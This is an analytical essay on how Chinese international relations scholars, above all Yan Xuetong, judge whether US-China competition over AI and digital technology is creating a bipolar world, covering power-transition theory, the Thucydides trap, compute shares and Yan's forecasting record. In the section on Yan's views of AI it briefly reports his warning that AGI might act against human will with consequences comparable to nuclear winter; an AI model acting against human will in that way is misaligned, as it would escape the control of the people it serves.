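# Chinese International Relations Scholars on AI, Bipolarity and the Thucydides Trap

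## The scholars and the ideas they argue with

Chinese scholars of international relations, the study of how states deal with one another, disagree about how competition over artificial intelligence (AI) affects world order. Yan Xuetong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that digital rivalry is putting the United States and China far ahead of every other country, creating a world with two leading powers. Others expect several leading powers, or a rivalry limited by mutual dependence. The debate reflects an older worry that a rising China and an established United States will drift into war. Xi Jinping, China's president, raised that worry with Donald Trump in May 2026 under its usual name, the Thucydides trap, as de Guzman reported in *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’* (2026).

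The main participants work at five universities. Yan is honorary dean of Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations (Jia, 2026, *Yan Xuetong*), and Da Wei, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao are also at Tsinghua. Wang Jisi and Qi Haotian are at Peking University and Di Dongsheng is at Renmin University, both in Beijing. Cai Cuihong is at Fudan University and Lu Chuanying is at Tongji University, both in Shanghai.

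### Polarity, power transition and the security dilemma

Polarity is the number of states whose power puts them in the top rank of the international system. Scholars call the Cold War order bipolar because the United States and the Soviet Union were far more powerful than all other states. An order with three or more states in the top rank is multipolar. Chinese authors usually measure power by comprehensive national power, meaning a state's military, economic, technological and political strength taken together. Yan also considers strategic relations, so a rich and technically advanced country may still not be a pole by his test. In a 2018 interview with Cankao Xiaoxi, a newspaper of the state news agency Xinhua, he said that strategic relations count as well as strength, and pointed out that other large countries were now choosing sides between Washington and Beijing issue by issue.

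Scholars also dispute why the number of great powers should matter. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist with whom Yan studied, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that an order with two great powers is more stable than one with three or more. Ren Xiao, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, thinks the end of the Cold War is evidence against the theory behind that claim. In an October 2025 article for *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, he argued that the two-power order ended because of changes in policy, ideology and domestic conditions, without either side gaining an absolute advantage. The article is available in English in Pekingnology's *Ren Xiao*.

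A power transition occurs when a rising state approaches or overtakes the leading state in power. A. F. K. Organski, the political scientist who set out the theory in 1958, thought peace was most secure when power was very unequal and war most likely when a dissatisfied challenger had nearly caught up. In the mid-seventeenth century, the Dutch Republic led the world in seaborne trade. According to the *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a collection of historical cases from Harvard's Belfer Center, England enlarged its fleet from 39 major ships in 1649 to 80 in 1651. By 1652 the two countries were at war.

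Scholars can agree that the world is bipolar and still disagree about whether it is safe. Waltz's theory implies that a world with only the United States and China at the top should be fairly stable, while Organski's implies that it is in danger for as long as China is close behind and discontented.

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response. The Belfer Center gives an example from the Thirty Years' War. Albrecht von Wallenstein, general of the Hapsburg emperor, planned a Baltic fleet because he feared that Sweden would intervene in Germany. He regarded the fleet as purely defensive, but the Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, saw it as an attempt to hem his country in. Gustavus argued for striking first, so that the fighting would take place on the enemy's soil, and in July 1630 he began the assault on the German coast that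 Wallenstein's plan had helped to bring about.

### Graham Allison's Thucydides trap

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, argues in *Destined for War* that when a major rising power threatens to displace a major ruling power, the tension between them often leads to war. He calls this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who attributed the Peloponnesian War to the rise of Athens and "the fear that this instilled in Sparta". The book is based on sixteen such rivalries that Allison's project found over the past five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war.

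Portugal and Spain are among Allison's four cases that did not end in war. After Columbus's voyage of 1492, they came close to fighting over the lands he found, but in 1494 they agreed on a dividing line in the Treaty of Tordesillas. Neither could easily afford a war, and both crowns feared excommunication by the pope. So Allison is describing a strong tendency toward war, which statesmen have sometimes managed to avoid.

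The strength of the tendency depends on how cases are counted. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes how the researchers did it. They searched standard histories for contests between rising and ruling powers that historians had identified since about 1500, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements between accounts. They counted as war any military conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year. They tried to include every case rather than a sample, which answers the charge that they picked convenient ones if they found them all, but they were still looking for more. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in the dataset they used meet their criteria, so even if the trap is real, most modern wars have had other causes.

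The same researchers concede that there is no agreed measure of national power. Historians therefore have to judge which state was "rising" and which was "ruling". Because there are only sixteen cases, reclassifying three of the twelve wars as peaceful outcomes would lower the share that ended in war from 75 per cent to 56. Fear is even harder to measure, but the argument depends on it, because a shift in power that alarmed no one would give the ruling state no reason to fight. Scholars face both problems when they try to decide how far AI has narrowed or widened the gap between the United States and China.

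### Chinese theories of international order

Western textbooks usually sort theories of international relations into realism, liberalism and constructivism, which focus on power, institutions and ideas respectively. Chinese scholars studied all three intensively from the 1980s on, many of them at American and British universities, and several then set out to build their own theories. Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller (2024), in *Reconceptualizing International Order*, reviewed four of these: Yan's moral realism, Qin Yaqing's relational theory, the symbiosis theory of Ren Xiao and his colleagues, and Zhao Tingyang's theory of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven".

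Yan himself classes moral realism as a branch of realism in the 2026 essay that Jia introduced to English readers. He shares other realists' premises that no authority stands above states, that states rationally pursue their own interests and define them in terms of power, and that each state has to look after itself. He adds political leadership to these premises. In his view, a rising state succeeds when its leadership is stronger than the dominant state's, and great powers decline for internal reasons. He told Cankao Xiaoxi that the Soviet Union fell because of its own strategic mistakes, not Western containment. He also blamed Japan's long slump on its failure to reform rather than on the Plaza Accord, the 1985 agreement that pushed up the value of the yen.

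"Moral" has a practical sense here. A leading state that keeps to the norms it preaches wins support at home and abroad, which makes it stronger. It doesn't have to be kind, but it needs to be credible to compete for followers. As Xiong and colleagues explain the theory, the dominant state must behave well itself before it can legitimately reward states that follow the rules and punish those that break them. Yan calls such leadership humane authority (*wangdao*) and contrasts it with tyranny and with hegemony, in which the leader applies one standard to allies and another to rivals.

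This theory is in some tension with talk of poles. In his 2026 essay, Yan wrote that theories based on the structure of the international system cannot explain why Trump's foreign policy differed so sharply from Joe Biden's, since the structure had stayed the same. But polarity is itself a structure. The two positions are compatible if the number of poles determines who the main contenders are and their leaders decide what they do. In that case, forecasting war or peace from the number of poles also requires some account of the leaders.

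Qin starts from relations rather than separate states. He argues that a state's interests and even its identity depend on its ties with others, and that order consists of continual bargaining, concession and trust-building. He therefore values bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), even where their visible results are modest. He wants relations to supplement rules, not replace them, though Xiong and colleagues note that he does not say how the two would work together. The rivalry between China and the Soviet Union is an awkward case for his theory, because close ties between the two communist states did not prevent it.

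Ren, who previously taught at Fudan, and the Shanghai scholars who share his symbiosis theory object to the idea that states must be alike, for instance all democracies, before they can cooperate. They regard difference as a resource because different states can complement one another. Their favourite precedent is the tributary system of old East Asia, in which the region's states dealt with imperial China on unequal terms. They hope globalisation will produce a modern equivalent, but they are vague about how. Zhao is also vague about how to reach his own goal, a political order whose basic unit is the whole world rather than the state.

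Much Chinese work on AI rivalry does not fit neatly into any of these schools. It stresses supply chains, common dangers, and the use of institutions and regular talks. One example is Cai Cuihong's "symbiotic competition", a term for rivalry within the limits of shared supply chains, risks and technical communities. The word "symbiotic" does not by itself place Cai in Ren's school.

Foreign readers often call such work liberal, but the scholars usually don't use that label themselves, and it can mislead. Xiong and colleagues observe that some symbiosis arguments at first look very similar to Western liberal ones. Yet Ren blames many conflicts on Western powers' insistence that others become like them, and Zhao holds that liberalism causes conflict. Even the term "moral realism" came from another scholar, Zhang Feng, who coined it in 2012 before Yan adopted it.

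### What the sources can and cannot tell a reader

Scholars in China have less freedom to choose their subjects than scholars in most Western countries. According to MERICS's *Decoding Chinese concepts for the global order*, a planning office under Communist Party control administers funding for all social science research and plays a key part in setting its agenda. Censorship also limits what scholars may publish. As a result, parts of their debate serve to test reactions to official policy ideas. An essay supporting government policy is weak evidence of its author's private views, and a scholar's silence on a subject is not evidence of agreement.

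Chinese scholars still disagree. At a Center for Strategic Translation panel in Washington, Nadège Rolland, an analyst of Chinese strategy, described establishment intellectuals as free to think as they wish, "but within certain limits". Jude Blanchette, another panellist, thought it a bad misreading to suppose that China has no discourse beyond Xi's own words. The historian David Ownby gave the example of Yao Yang, a Peking University economist who published a long article on 2 July 2021, the day after the Party's centenary celebrations, urging China to adapt Marxism by way of Confucianism. The Party had been talking for weeks about making Marxism Chinese, but not about Confucianism. Because Yao attacked nobody and didn't name Xi, a foreign reader could easily take the article for routine.

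Yan and Ren have both written about Xi's campaign for an "autonomous knowledge system", a social science on China's own terms. Writing in the Party's journal, Ren urged colleagues to turn Xi's diplomatic doctrine into academic concepts, according to Pekingnology's translation. Yan, however, complained in a journal supervised by the Foreign Ministry that the many conferences on intellectual independence had produced little knowledge, and insisted that scholars need the right to choose their own questions and methods.

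China's government officially favours a multipolar world, so a scholar who counts only two poles is contradicting an official preference. Yan did so in 2018, when he told the state newspaper Cankao Xiaoxi that multipolarity was no longer possible, and the paper printed the remark. Evidently the preference does not rule out a contrary forecast, at least from someone of Yan's standing. It may still tempt less prominent authors to find more poles than the evidence supports, so it is useful to check whether a Chinese scholar's prediction of several poles rests on a comparison of strength or only on the desirability of the outcome.

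The intended reader also matters. During the debate over China's "peaceful rise", scholars working in China wrote differently in Chinese and English. In Chinese, they concentrated on domestic issues, discussed the use of military force at length and asked how to protect China's territorial sovereignty. In English, they focused on the international setting, named the attitudes of China's neighbours as the main obstacle, and described China's intentions in the discipline's standard vocabulary. That debate predates the present AI rivalry, and authors may behave differently now, but the difference is a good reason not to judge a scholar by English articles alone. Yan also speaks to business audiences. In a Shenzhen speech, presented in Sinification's *Yan Xuetong Warns Chinese Businesses That Deglobalisation is Here to Stay*, he said Chinese firms should review their long-term strategies.

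People who read no Chinese depend on someone else's choice of what to translate. Blanchette, who co-directs a translation project, told the Center for Strategic Translation panel that this choice is very subjective, and that some people dig out a single document to support a story they already want to tell about China. Individual words can also be hard to translate. *Wangdao*, Yan's "humane authority", literally means "the kingly way", and as Xiong and colleagues point out, it often refers to benevolent government within a country, not leadership abroad. Yan and Ren both checked the English versions of their recent essays, and Yan revised his. Such checks guard against mistakes, but they also let an author adjust the wording for foreigners.

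Yan probably looks more dominant from abroad than he is in China because of which work is available in English. Princeton University Press has published his books in English, while most symbiosis theorists publish only in Chinese and few foreigners know their work. Popularity inside China isn't a reliable guide for translators either. In *Development Orientation and Reflection of China’s International Relations Discipline*, Yan criticised his own field for chasing viral content at the expense of careful study.

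Direct contact, which might correct these distortions, has been shrinking. In a 2024 article, translated in The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong warns of insulation of International Relations discipline in China*, Yan reported fewer foreign teachers and students, fewer international conferences in China and fewer translations of foreign scholarship. He added that most Chinese universities had stopped encouraging staff to submit articles to foreign journals.

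## Yan Xuetong's case that digital competition makes two poles

Yan forecast a bipolar world before he gave digital technology any special role in it. In his 2013 book *Inertia of History*, he predicted that China would become a global superpower by 2023 at the latest and that its rivalry with the United States would make the world bipolar. In *A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One*, Yan (2015) based this forecast on the strength of the major powers and the strategic relations among them. He wrote that China was the only major country that could narrow its gap with the United States over the next decade, and he put India's strength at less than an eighth of America's.

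He expressed strength as a formula:

comprehensive national power = political power × (military power + economic power + cultural power)

In Yan's formula, political power multiplies everything else, so a government that becomes 10 per cent more effective makes its country 10 per cent stronger, even if the economy and the army stay the same size. Yan used this to explain how China's power could grow faster while its economy slowed. He offered no way to measure political power, so readers can't check the result. Technology has no term of its own in the formula and appears in the essay only as a means of competition, alongside the pursuit of friendly ties.

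After US Vice President Mike Pence's harsh speech about China in October 2018, Yan (2018) judged that American hegemony was over and that bipolarity was about to return, with China as "the junior superpower". In *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age*, Yan (2020) dated the start of the two-power rivalry to 2019, named digital competition as its main driver and expected the bipolar order to last at least two more decades.

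Yan's second book of predictions, *Inflection of History*, appeared in December 2025 and covers the years to 2035. In it he calls China and the United States the only two superpowers, according to *How Could the Narrowing Gap Between China and America Reshape Global Power in 2035?* (2026). Jia's *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* presents Yan's own summary, in which the real contest moves to cyberspace, digital technology, AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

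Yan does not set out the digital argument as a list, but his writings since 2020 supply these steps:

1. Digital technology is becoming the main source of national wealth.
2. Cybersecurity is becoming the core of national security.
3. The United States and China far exceed every other country in digital technology.
4. Digital systems depend on technical standards, so other states have to choose between American and Chinese technology, issue by issue.
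5. A state's rank depends on its strength and its strategic relations. The United States and China lead in the strength that now matters most, and other states align themselves around these two, so the order has two poles.

Yan had already concluded in 2013 and 2015, without relying on digital technology, that there would be two poles, so that conclusion could be right even if his claims about digital technology are wrong.

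### Wealth and security in the digital age

In *Counter-Globalization and China's Foreign Policy Option*, Yan (2024) describes the creation of digital wealth as a cycle. Companies collect data, process and analyse it, and sell products and services based on the results. Customers generate more data by using these, and the cycle starts again on a larger scale. Data grows with use, unlike natural resources, which shrink. Yan concludes that the digital economy expands exponentially faster than the rest of the economy, and that China can't compete with the United States unless it keeps the cycle going.

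As evidence, Yan (2021), in *Avoiding War, but Always Worried*, wrote that the digital economy, broadly defined, made up more than half of American GDP and nearly 40 per cent of China's. Shen Yi (2023), in *Building a New International Political and Economic Order for the Digital Age*, cites similar figures for 47 countries from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Their digital economies grew by 15.6 per cent in 2021 to $38.1 trillion, or 45 per cent of their GDP.

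The estimate depends heavily on what "broadly defined" includes. The institute counted 45 per cent of the value added in services as digital, 24 per cent in industry and 9 per cent in agriculture. These figures measure how far digital tools have spread through the economy, not how much output would disappear without them. The same estimate puts the average digital share in rich countries at 56 per cent, so an American share of "more than half" is ordinary for a rich country. The measure that best supports Yan on wealth is therefore weak evidence that two countries stand apart from the rest.

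Yan reasons that economic competition won't drive the two powers to war, because data, unlike natural resources, grows with use. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because training and running models also takes chips and electricity, and both can run short. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) reports a common view in the industry that the main limit on AI's growth has shifted from chips to power. Zhou writes that in April 2026 OpenAI paused a large computing project in north-east England, where industrial electricity cost about four times as much as in the United States and a grid connection could take three to eight years.

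Yan makes a bolder claim about security. He argued in 2021 that no war can improve a country's cybersecurity, and that cybersecurity now matters more than territory. He often cites Ukraine. According to ThePrint's *There can never be a ‘G2’ with US & China* (2026), he said at a lecture in Delhi in February 2026 that European help in cyberspace had partly made up for Ukraine's weakness in conventional arms. But the two armies are fighting over land, and cyber strength is one factor in who holds it. Yan also credits nuclear weapons with preventing a direct war between China and the United States. Cybersecurity has clearly become more important, but his examples don't show that it has replaced physical security as the core of national security.

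### How far the two countries are ahead

Yan usually measures the lead of the United States and China over other countries by GDP. In *Emerging Bipolarity in the Current Global Order* (2023), he compares shares of the world economy in 1990 and 2022. The American share went from 26 to 25 per cent and China's rose from 1 to 18 per cent, while those of Japan, Germany and Britain fell. He describes Japan's economy in the 1990s as two-thirds the size of America's, though the 1990 shares he gives, 14 and 26 per cent, make it just over half. The trend he describes still holds. In his 2024 essay, he puts the American share at 24 per cent and China's at 17.7, and every other major power's economy at less than a quarter the size of China's.

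In the 2023 essay he insists that relative strength is what counts in international competition. This is a stricter test than the one he used in 2015, when he reasoned that China would widen its gap with smaller powers just by growing as fast as they did. If one economy is worth 10 and another 2, and both grow by half, the gap rises from 8 to 12, but the larger economy is still five times the size of the smaller one. The GDP figures meet the stricter test because the ratios have changed.

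Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is a better measure of digital strength than GDP. Cai Cuihong cites a 2025 US Federal Reserve note that put the US share of the world's advanced AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at about 14, leaving 12 per cent for all other countries. Together the two countries now have about 90 per cent of global computing power. They employ some 70 per cent of the world's top machine-learning researchers and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined.

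Europe, the most obvious candidate for a third pole, is well behind. Zhou reports that only 13 per cent of EU businesses use AI and that Europe must get 60 per cent of its AI chips from Nvidia, an American company. The EU has set aside €20 billion for very large AI computing centres. Stargate, an American computing project, has a planned cost of $500 billion, which is far more, although the comparison is loose because Stargate relies on private investors and the European money is a public fund.

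In an interview presented by Feng (2025), *Prof. YAO Xu on Global AI Shifts and China’s Strategic Role*, the Fudan University researcher Yao Xu said other countries have a critical window of a few years to avoid falling permanently behind "as US-China dominance solidifies". He agrees with Yan about the direction of change but thinks other governments could still prevent the result.

### Bipolarity or American primacy

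The compute figures raise a difficulty for Yan's case. By the Federal Reserve's numbers, the United States has more than five times as much advanced AI compute as China. China's share is 14 percent, so it trails the United States by 60 percentage points and can lead any other country by at most 14. A reader who saw only these numbers would probably describe one dominant power, a distant second and a group of countries further behind.

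On model quality, however, Zhou concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models keeps narrowing. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked fourth of 189 models in tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator. Zhou notes that it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, from the American company Anthropic, and came first in a test of writing code for web pages. Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, released models in 2026 that scored close to or above the best American ones on particular tests of programming and cybersecurity. American companies have since released stronger models, and in December 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. Zhou writes that Europe's companies are looking for openings mainly in applications.

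Which of these measures matters more depends on what makes a state a pole. The National Interest's *America Is Navigating a Bipolar Era Amid a Growing Chinese Threat* discusses the work of Øystein Tunsjø, a Norwegian scholar who builds on Kenneth Waltz. On this account, a system is bipolar when two states are "in a league by themselves". This depends on how far the second state is ahead of the third, and Russia, India and Japan are far behind China. Scholars still call the Cold War bipolar, although the Soviet economy was always much smaller than the American one. By this definition, a large American lead over China does not refute Yan's case.

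A better argument for American primacy starts from Yan's own view of chips. In 2023 he wrote that they are the core of digital technology, and that Washington was trying to slow China down by restricting them. If he is right about chips, compute is the most important measure of digital strength, and it is also the one on which China looks weakest. A country whose rival can limit its access to the decisive resource is a weaker kind of pole than the Soviet Union was, since the Soviets did not need American suppliers to build their nuclear weapons.

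Chinese companies have so far stayed near the frontier despite this handicap, which suggests that compute is not all that matters. But a lead in compute may take years to produce better models, and compute also limits how many people and companies can use a model at once. On present evidence, AI has two leading countries, but they are far from equal. That fits Yan's 2018 phrase "junior superpower" better than his prediction of near-equality by 2035.

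Yu Tiejun, who heads Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, told a forum in Singapore that the United States has many opportunities in technological innovation and should compete with more confidence (Ang, 2026, *The U.S. should be ‘more confident’ and less worried about losing ground*). Yu was trying to calm American fears, so his remark doesn't measure either side's strength.

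Yan has changed his mind about the gap between the United States and China. SCMP's *China's strength gap with the US will widen as competition deepens* reports that he told a Tsinghua seminar on forecasting that the American lead might widen over the next ten years, without giving a reason. In his January 2026 summary, he expects the gap to be much smaller by 2035. Donald Trump had returned to office in between, and Yan told his Delhi audience that Trump's policies, particularly on immigration, were weakening America's national power. Both predictions are consistent with his two-pole forecast, which is about how far the two countries are ahead of everyone else.

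### Standards and choosing sides

Yan (2020) predicted in *Implications of China-US Competition in the Digital Age* that each country's attitude to American and Chinese digital technology would be crucial to its relations with the two powers. His 2026 summary uses Brazil and Japan as examples. He expects Brazil's greatest cyber threat to come from the United States, so Brazil will want Chinese help with cybersecurity and will probably adopt Chinese technical standards. Japan will probably adopt American standards, and because shared standards make digital business easier, Yan thinks it may end up with more digital trade with the United States than with China.

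Japan is a poor example of standards deciding a country's alignment, though. Yan explains Japan's choice by its heavy reliance on American military protection, and adds that military security takes precedence over economic interests. On this account, the standards follow from the alliance. Brazil's choice also starts from a security worry. Standards may strengthen an alignment and make it harder to leave, but they don't create it in either case.

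Yan expects that in 2035, Brazil and Russia will side with China overall, while France and Germany will hedge by keeping good relations with both powers to avoid depending on either. India, Japan and Britain would also hedge but lean towards the United States, though they would be less willing to help contain China. Within these broad positions, countries would choose sides issue by issue.

Yan's view of whether countries will hedge or choose sides has shifted repeatedly. In the 2020 lecture he expected most of the world to hedge. By May 2023 he thought East Asia was tilting towards Washington, after countries including India, Indonesia and Vietnam had joined the American-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. That December, according to Thomas's *The World in 2024 as Viewed by Yan Xuetong (Part 1)* (2024), he told a Chinese news site that many East Asian states were choosing sides, contrary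 to his own prediction. The 2026 summary again predicts a good deal of hedging.

If taking sides and refusing to take sides both count as signs of bipolarity, then alignment can't test the theory. A better test is whether large countries have a third option, such as another supplier of advanced models or another set of standards. The EU has its own rules, in the AI Act of 2024, but it still buys most of its technology. Chinese companies have also made the choice less stark by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who accepts the licence and has the hardware can download and run Kimi K3. Zhou notes that Europe is bringing in Chinese open models, among others, to depend less on a single American supplier. A German company that does this is hedging, not joining a Chinese camp.

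### An uneasy peace instead of a Cold War

Yan uses the term "Cold War" narrowly. In 2015 he listed three necessary conditions: mutual nuclear deterrence, ideology as the main source of conflict, and proxy wars as the main means of competing. He argues that only nuclear deterrence remains. He first thought that a dispute over international norms had replaced ideology as the main source of conflict, but from 2020 he named digital technology instead.

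He has a practical reason for thinking ideology matters less. During the Cold War, a superpower gained when another country adopted its political system. Today, he wrote in 2024, changing a country's regime does not give the winner better technology or faster growth. China's system is also hard to export because it centres on its own Communist Party, and populism at home has weakened America's interest in spreading liberal democracy. At a press briefing reported in The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong says digital space is even more important than people realize*, he said he expected no new Cold War because of the importance of digital space.

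Other realists use the term "Cold War" more loosely. The Autumn 2020 issue of *The Chinese Journal of International Politics* (Volume 13, Issue 3), which opened with Yan's article on digital rivalry, also carried an article by the American scholar Christopher Layne on preventing "the China-U.S. Cold War" from turning hot.

Yan's own record of events seems to weaken his claim about ideology. In the 2026 summary he calls 2015 to 2024 a period of severe ideological conflict between China and the United States. That period includes the first five years of the rivalry in which, by his 2020 account, technology had already replaced ideology as the main driver. He could reply that governments used ideological language while competing over something else, and in 2024 he did say that American administrations used ideology only as an instrument. This reply is plausible, but it makes his theory harder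 to test, because any ideological quarrel can then count as cover for a technological one.

Yan calls the result an "uneasy peace", with no direct war between the two powers and few proxy wars, but plenty of broken agreements, double dealing, cyberattacks and technological decoupling (the deliberate cutting of technical and commercial ties). He expects foreign policy to mix Cold War habits of thought with newer digital ones.

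The unease comes largely from inside each country. In the 2021 essay, Yan describes three ways digital technology threatens governments. The digital economy causes discontent by widening the gap between rich and poor, cyberattacks deepen political divisions, and social media can turn public opinion against a government almost immediately. Leaders therefore worry about staying in power as well as about national security, and they are less sure of staying in power. Jia's *Yan Xuetong on the era of regression in international politics* presents a 2023 article in which Yan links both Trump's victory in 2016 and his defeat in 2020 to online opinion.

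This fear differs from an ordinary security dilemma, in which a government can count a rival's ships. Governments often can't tell whether online anger began at home or abroad, and states have agreed on few rules about what they may do in cyberspace. Yan thinks China and the United States will find it easier to prevent a proxy war than to manage cyberattacks on each other. He cites the November 2021 video summit between Xi and Joe Biden as an example of successful restraint, crediting it with reducing the danger over Taiwan.

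The war in Ukraine is the hardest case for Yan's forecast of "few proxy wars", which he made two years before the full-scale invasion. The United States and its allies have armed one side. Yan points out that the war has not become a direct conflict among major powers, and that recent wars have killed far fewer people than those of most of the twentieth century. By 2024, however, he expected armed conflicts to become more frequent because leaders would use force abroad to stay in office. The peace he forecasts is between the two strongest states and offers little protection to anyone else.

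### What Yan says about AI itself

Most of this argument is about digital technology in general. The abstract of the 2020 article mentions cybersecurity and the digital economy but not AI. The 2023 essay mentions AI in a paraphrase of the UN secretary-general, and it lists "OpenAI", a company, among American-led clubs of countries. A year later, Yan wrote that a person working with a system like ChatGPT could produce as much as a factory.

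Yan gives AI more attention in his work from 2026. In the summary of his new book, he warns that AGI might act against human will, with consequences as bad as a nuclear winter. He expects the two powers to agree on some rules for AGI, but also to compete to build more intelligent weapons and reorganise their armed forces around them. At a briefing in June 2026, he named AI and Trump's changeable policies as the two main influences on world order over the next year or two. 21st Century Business Herald's *Expert Says AI Is Drawing Up a New International Order* (2026) reports that he expects AI to lead to a new way of classifying states within ten years, as technological capability replaces ideology as the main force in relations between them.

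He gives much less reasoning for these forecasts than for his account of data and wealth. The last one also seems inconsistent with his earlier work. If digital technology had already displaced ideology by 2019, AI can't be displacing it now, though it may be taking the change further.

Yan's general argument about digital competition doesn't fit AI exactly. Many countries have large digital economies, but very few can build leading AI models, so AI is much better evidence than the digital economy as a whole that the United States and China are far ahead of other countries. It is worse evidence that the two are becoming equals, because the United States leads in compute.

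### How well his earlier forecasts did

Yan deserves credit for making predictions that people can check. *China rises in an unstable world* (2026), a survey of Chinese forecasts by the Swedish National China Centre (NKK), found that the forecasts seldom give an explicit time horizon. Yan's *Inertia of History* gives one, and in January 2024 he reviewed the book with other scholars at the Tsinghua seminar.

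By his count, the book contained 298 predictions. He left out two for lack of data and gave himself half a point for predicting that China and the United States would have the most internet users, because India had overtaken the United States. His final score was 243.5 out of 296, or 82.3 per cent. In the review, which Jia presents in English, Yan says that a score above 65 per cent confirms that a method is scientifically sound, and that one near 85 per cent approaches practical value. He doesn't explain where these thresholds come from. He compares his score with weather forecasts, which he puts at about 90 per cent accurate two days ahead and 70 per cent at four days.

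The percentage means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Suppose 200 of the 296 were near-certainties and he got them all right. He would then have scored 43.5 out of 96 on the rest, or about 45 per cent. A forecaster can easily reach a high figure by including safe predictions. In its *China 2025 Outlook Review* (2026), SinoInsider, which publishes forecasts about Chinese politics, gave itself 84.4 per cent for getting 27 of 32 predictions right. One of the 27 was that the Communist Party would probably not change its propaganda about Xi very much.

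Yan writes that correctly predicting what most people already expect adds little. His example is the prediction that China would pull further ahead of other major powers between 2013 and 2023, which is one of the main supports of the two-pole forecast. He was right about this, but by his own standard the prediction added little.

Scoring also depends on judgement. Deciding whether China has become a "global superpower" is much harder than checking which country has the most internet users, but Yan's total counts each prediction the same. Many of the 296 predictions probably also depended on the same few trends, so they are not all independent tests. The total would have been more convincing, even if lower, if outside judges had agreed on the criteria in 2013 and then scored the predictions.

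In the book, Yan overestimated China's growth, an error he put down partly to national pride. He expected China's neighbours to seek closer ties as it grew stronger, but Japan, South Korea and the Philippines became less cooperative. He also predicted that by 2023 disputes in the South China Sea would no longer be the major problem for South-East Asian countries, but the quarrel between China and the Philippines escalated that year. He was most surprised that the United States became the main force undermining liberal norms, because theory had led him to expect a leading power to defend the rules it had made. Many of the errors came late in the decade, especially in 2022 and 2023.

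Yan was good at predicting the balance of strength but much worse at predicting how governments would respond to it. His record is a reason to take the claim about two very strong states seriously. It gives much less support to his forecasts of where Brazil, Germany or Japan will stand in 2035, which are the kind he got wrong before. Many of the new predictions are also favorable to China, such as the one that its strategic credibility may exceed America's, even though Yan warned forecasters against national bias in his own review. The new predictions will also be harder to score, because most of them are worded as things that "may" happen in the English version, which Yan checked, and so can't be proved wrong.

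### Two poles and no leader

Before meeting Xi in October 2025, Trump revived the term "G-2", which suggests that the United States and China might run the world together. Yan rejected the idea in Delhi the following February. He said that the two countries are competitors and can no more lead jointly now than Washington and Moscow could during the Cold War. StratNews Global's *G-2 Not Feasible, G-0 Era Coming, Says Chinese Expert* (2026) reports his prediction that for the coming decade "the global order will be based on no leadership", a situation known as "G-0".

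Yan made this less clear by also saying that "G-2 means bipolarity". Bipolarity and leadership are easy to separate, because leadership requires strong states to spend some of their power on common problems and requires others to follow. Two countries can be far stronger than the rest and still refuse to support world order, or cancel out each other's efforts. In a 2018 interview with Cankao Xiaoxi, Yan had already predicted a two-power world that would probably have no global leader, because the great powers did not want the burden.

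His theory of leadership, which stresses credibility, supports the same conclusion. He thinks Trump's return has cost the United States much of its credibility. Allies treated the first Trump presidency as an exception, but they now have to plan for the possibility that any American policy will last only four years. Yan doesn't expect China to take over as global leader. Synapse's *China has no intention to replace US as a global leader* (2026) summarises a talk in which he described China as responding to what America chooses to abandon, without trying to seize its position. In Delhi he said that China, India and Russia were promoting multilateralism because no single country has the means or the will to lead, so several have to do it together.

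Yan still leaves room for the two powers to act jointly on particular dangers. He expects them to negotiate rules for AI between themselves and then seek wider support, much as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear non-proliferation. That would be a limited form of joint leadership, which his Cold War example shows bitter rivals have managed before. Writing from Singapore after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Tan (2026) made a similar judgement in *A bipolar world is taking shape*, arguing that the two countries' growing dominance makes it more important for them to manage their rivalry but also harder for them to cooperate.

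## Chinese objections to the two-pole account

Few Chinese scholars deny that the United States and China are the two strongest countries. Yan's critics ask whether that is enough to make the order bipolar, how long bipolarity will last, and whether counting states can describe power over AI at all. Others worry that AGI might give one of the two such a large lead that only one pole would remain.

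### Two superpowers without two camps

Wang Jisi, a veteran Peking University scholar, called the present order "two superpowers and many strong powers" in an online conversation at the University of Hong Kong in December 2025, according to The Star's *Beyond bipolar*. The phrase adapts an older Chinese description of the years after the Cold War, "one superpower and many strong powers". Wang agrees that Washington and Beijing are at the top, but he won't call the order bipolar because the world no longer has two opposing alliance systems, as it did during the Cold War. America's alliances are intact but weaker, he said, and China is a non-aligned country with few allies. Most other governments are "multi-aligned". European countries, for example, are allied with the United States but also want closer relations with China and India.

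Wang thinks the division between developed and developing countries matters more than any other. This is partly why he rejects Trump's term "G2". Some Chinese might like the term's implied recognition of China as number two, he said, but he could not think of any other country that would accept the idea.

Yan could agree with most of this and still call the order bipolar if he judged it by strength alone, but he also considers strategic relations. In an essay available from the Carnegie Endowment (2012), he expected that within five years only the United States and China would be able to spend more than $100 billion a year on defence, and he saw economic power moving towards a bipolar structure. But he still counted the United States as the only superpower in strategic relations.

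Wang's objection draws on Yan's own distinction between strength and strategic relations. To answer it, Yan has to show that China's strategic relations have changed as well as its strength. His observation in 2023 that East Asian states were choosing sides doesn't help much, because he thought the region was tilting towards Washington. It would be better evidence if countries such as Brazil sided with China, but Yan's expectation that they will do so by 2035 is a forecast.

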